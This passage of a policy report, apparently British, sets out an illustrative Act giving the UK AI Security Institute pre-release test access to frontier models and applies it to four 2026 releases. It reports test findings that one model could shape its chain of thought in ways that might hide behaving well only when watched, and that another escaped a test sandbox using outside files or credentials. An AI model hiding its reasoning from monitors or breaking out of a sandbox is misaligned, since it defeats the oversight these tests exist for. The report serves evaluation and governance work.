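Technical cooperation has sometimes survived these disputes. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, the same month as the suspension. The Kimi K3 assessment followed in July 2026, while the deal's future was still uncertain. But two months later, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI. Good relations between CAISI and AISI evidently did not protect access to the models Britain most wanted to test.

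The UK could also withdraw. British ministers might stop sharing results during a trade dispute, or because they no longer trusted CAISI's independence. The developer would then face the separate tests that the programme was supposed to avoid, so the plan should cover tests already under way. The simplest rule is that each institute keeps the logs it has received and finishes its own part, and the testing period continues without restarting.

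For the fallback to work, AISI must be able to run the tests that CAISI normally leads. It would need staff qualified to judge answers about chemical and biological weapons, and its own set of questions, because it might lose access to the American ones. The institutes could maintain those skills by swapping roles on every third or fourth model. AISI would lead the biology tests on those models while CAISI's experts were still available to check its work.

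## Applying the duty to four model releases

A single short Act could combine most of the drafting choices made so far. The version below is an illustration for trying those choices on real releases, and the British government has not proposed it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report of 18 November, contains the closest parliamentary proposal and lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants such a bill in the next session, and a regulator separate from AISI that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. The illustrative Act is much narrower and covers only testing.

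### An illustrative duty

> (1) This Act binds whoever controls access to a frontier model, and every other company in the same group, wherever they are.
>
> (2) A developer owes the duty for a model it offers in the United Kingdom or intends to offer there. For this purpose, all versions of the same underlying model count as one. The Secretary of State may extend the duty to any other model if there is good reason to think it seriously and directly threatens people in the United Kingdom.
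>
> (3) The developer must give AISI remote access to the most capable version that anyone outside its group will receive or, if it keeps the model to itself, the version its own staff use. It must switch off every filter it can, and provide the chain of thought and its own test results. Access continues for six months after release.
>
> (4) The developer may not offer the model in the United Kingdom until AISI has had working access for 21 days. A small preview for vetted organisations may start at once if AISI receives the model the same day.
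>
> (5) A developer pays no penalty so far as a foreign law or binding order prevents it from giving access, but clause (4) still applies. A foreign government's request is not a binding order.
>
> (6) Days spent on a joint test count towards the 21. The Secretary of State may accept a US test instead if it covers the same version and risks, ends in a written finding and comes with the evidence.

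The 21 days are calendar days, so the period is a week shorter than the 20 working days suggested earlier. Developers would find it easier to accept, but AISI would have less time to repeat tests that went wrong.

### The four releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after AISI had tested it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

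Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 two days earlier, together with Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable as generally available and Mythos as limited to certain US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page confirms that only "a small set of vetted organizations" could use Mythos 5.1 at launch.

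Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. It set no date for a wider release and was taking part in the voluntary US process for pre-release access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. But it clearly intended one. The AI commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model card lists the Gemini app, the API and Google's business products as places where Argon will be available.

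The fourth case is a hypothetical model that an American company uses for months to write its own code and do research, without offering it to anyone outside the company. Companies use models internally before release. For example, according to Astra's system card, OpenAI first limited access to the model within the company and then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

The table applies the illustrative duty as if it had been in force throughout 2026.

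| Model | Does the duty apply? | Can AISI get access? | Can Washington stop it? | What sanction remains? | Would a US or joint test count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, because OpenAI sells it widely | Yes, through an API, though 21 days may reveal too little | Only with a binding order | Ban on UK release; fine if no order forbids access | A joint test would; a US test would need a written finding and evidence |
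| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes, because Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model | Yes, through an API | Only with a binding order | Ban on Fable 5.1 in the UK; fine if no order forbids access | As for Astra, if the test covers the version with looser safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, because Google intends a wide release | Yes; AISI was testing it by 12 October | Only with a binding order, which could also affect Google DeepMind's London staff | Ban on wide UK release; fine or court order if no order forbids access | As for Astra |
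| Internal model | Only if a minister finds a serious and direct threat | Only if AISI learns that the model exists | Yes, with a binding order | Fine if no order forbids access; no UK release to ban | Yes, on the same terms, but there may be no US test |

### GPT-6 Astra: what AISI can learn in 21 days

AISI had voluntary access to Astra, so the difficult question is how much it could have learned in three weeks. On 1 December, AISI reported that Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both completed its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated attack on the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", although the simulated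 network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

Astra had been on the market for almost three months by then. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the successful GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about £38 in model usage. AISI can run an existing test quickly and cheaply, but it could not have designed this one in 21 days. The six months of access after release in clause (3) may matter more than an extra week of access before release.

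Astra's chain of thought is also less reliable evidence than that of earlier models. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote little or no reasoning more often. Although Astra was following instructions in these experiments, a model with this much control could leave out signs that it was behaving well only because it was being watched. OpenAI's monitors caught sabotage much more often when they could see the model's actions. AISI should therefore give more weight to what Astra does in a test than to its written reasoning.

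### Claude Mythos 5.1: whether the duty applies at all

Clause (2) counts Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as one model. Fable 5.1 was generally available, so the duty applies, assuming Anthropic sold it in Britain. Clause (3) then entitles AISI to the most capable version that any outside organisation receives, which is Mythos 5.1. The earlier discussion of market access assumed that the two were separate models. On that assumption, the Act would not cover Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer it in Britain.

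This is reasonable because someone who gets past Fable's safeguards may gain the same abilities that Mythos offers openly. In the next generation, Fable 5.2, Anthropic's filters block high-risk cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. AISI tested the model underlying both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One test for both versions is therefore practical, at least when the developer cooperates.

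Anthropic's results suggest that a British test of Mythos 5.1 would have been worthwhile. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping it. Mythos 5.1 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

If Anthropic had refused to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, clause (4) would have kept Fable 5.1 out of Britain. That gives AISI leverage, but British customers would lose a model with strong safeguards because of a dispute about one they could not buy, so a minister might hesitate to enforce the ban. Anthropic could also avoid the rule by training Mythos separately, although that would cost much more than changing the filters.

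The technology site tbreak reported that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more American and international partners. That suggests US officials had some influence over who received it, but clause (5) would excuse Anthropic only if those officials had issued a binding order.

### Gemini 4 Argon: whether a London headquarters protects access

Google DeepMind's London headquarters makes it easier to serve a notice but does not prevent an American order. Suppose the Commerce Department sent Google a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, forbidding access by any foreign person. If American companies in the group controlled the servers, they would have to shut out AISI, and perhaps also DeepMind's British researchers, some of whom presumably helped to build the model.

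That would disrupt Google's own work far more than the June order disrupted Anthropic's, so American officials would have a strong reason to exempt Google's employees. They exempted Anthropic's foreign staff within two weeks. But an exemption for employees would not necessarily cover AISI. A Google researcher in London might have a working account but be forbidden to let a government tester use it. Clause (5) would protect Google from a fine to the extent that the order prevented access, but clause (4) would still stop it launching Argon widely in Britain.

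No such order is known to have applied to Argon. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says AISI was testing Argon by 12 October, a day after a newspaper reported that the White House had dropped its September request. If AISI first had working access on 12 October, Google could have launched Argon widely in Britain from 2 November.

The preview exception in clause (4) would have let British organisations join the Fairwind Program from the start. That could have mattered to British hospitals, because Google says early testing of Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide.

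### The internal model: finding a threat before testing for it

The minister needs evidence of a threat before AISI can test the internal model, but the test might be the only way to get that evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes the American and Chinese companies that build most of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The other three cases show that this goes too far for companies with British customers, but it is much closer to the truth for a model that has no customers.

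Evidence could come from an incident, a US government warning or an employee who reports a danger. The committee also lists mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the ten gaps, and both would help a minister use clause (2). The developer might also disclose the danger. OpenAI's safety rules required safeguards for Astra even inside the company because of its hacking abilities. A public statement of that kind about an unreleased model might justify a notice.

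Even a valid notice might achieve little. The company could challenge the notice in court for months, and an American order would excuse it from paying a fine. The illustrative duty also does not allow Britain to block the company's other models.

A joint test with CAISI would probably be the best way to get access, because CAISI already has agreements with several developers. However, those agreements mainly cover evaluation before public release, and the company in this example has no release planned. If CAISI has not tested the model, Britain has no American result to accept.

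### How long British customers would wait

The timing example assumes that the developer gives American officials the model on day 0 and does not launch anywhere until their review ends. It then launches in Britain as soon as AISI has had its 21 days. The 30-day review matches the maximum in the June executive order, and the possible 30-day extension comes from the American AI Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

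| How the tests run | UK launch after a 30-day US review | Delay behind the US | UK launch if the review lasts 60 days | Delay behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI starts when the US review ends | Day 51 | 21 days | Day 81 | 21 days |
| AISI starts on day 30 in either case | Day 51 | 21 days | Day 60 | None |
| Both start on day 0 | Day 30 | None | Day 60 | None |
| AISI and CAISI test jointly from day 0 | Day 30 | None | Day 60 | None |

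If AISI gets working access on day *s* and the American review lasts *r* days, the British launch is delayed by *s* + 21 − *r* days, or not at all if that number is negative. AISI can therefore start as late as day 9 of a 30-day review, or day 39 of a 60-day review, without delaying the British launch.

If AISI has to wait for the US review to end, an extension always postpones both launches by 30 days. But if AISI can start on day 30 while the US review continues, the extension gives AISI time to finish, and British customers get the model on the same day as American ones. Ministers should therefore ask Washington for a fixed date when AISI may start, even if they cannot get permission for it to start on day 0.

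The hypothetical developer in the earlier examples would lose about £5.2 million in sales from a 21-day delay in Britain, and about £247 million from a 30-day extension that postponed the launch everywhere. It would therefore have much more reason to press American officials for a quick decision than to resist a British test.

Starting early has a drawback if the review is extended. AISI would finish on day 21, but the model would launch on day 60, and the developer might have changed it by then. AISI won't know on day 0 whether an extension is coming, so it should run its main tests at the start and repeat some of them on the final version. The developer would have to keep the account open for the repeat tests, as clause (3) requires.

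A 21-day joint test would bring both launches forward only if American officials accepted it in place of their own 30-day review. Otherwise, the launch date would be the same as with two separate tests that start together.

Britain does not fully control which row of the table applies. A binding American order could deny AISI access until the review ended, which would cause the 21-day delay in the first row.
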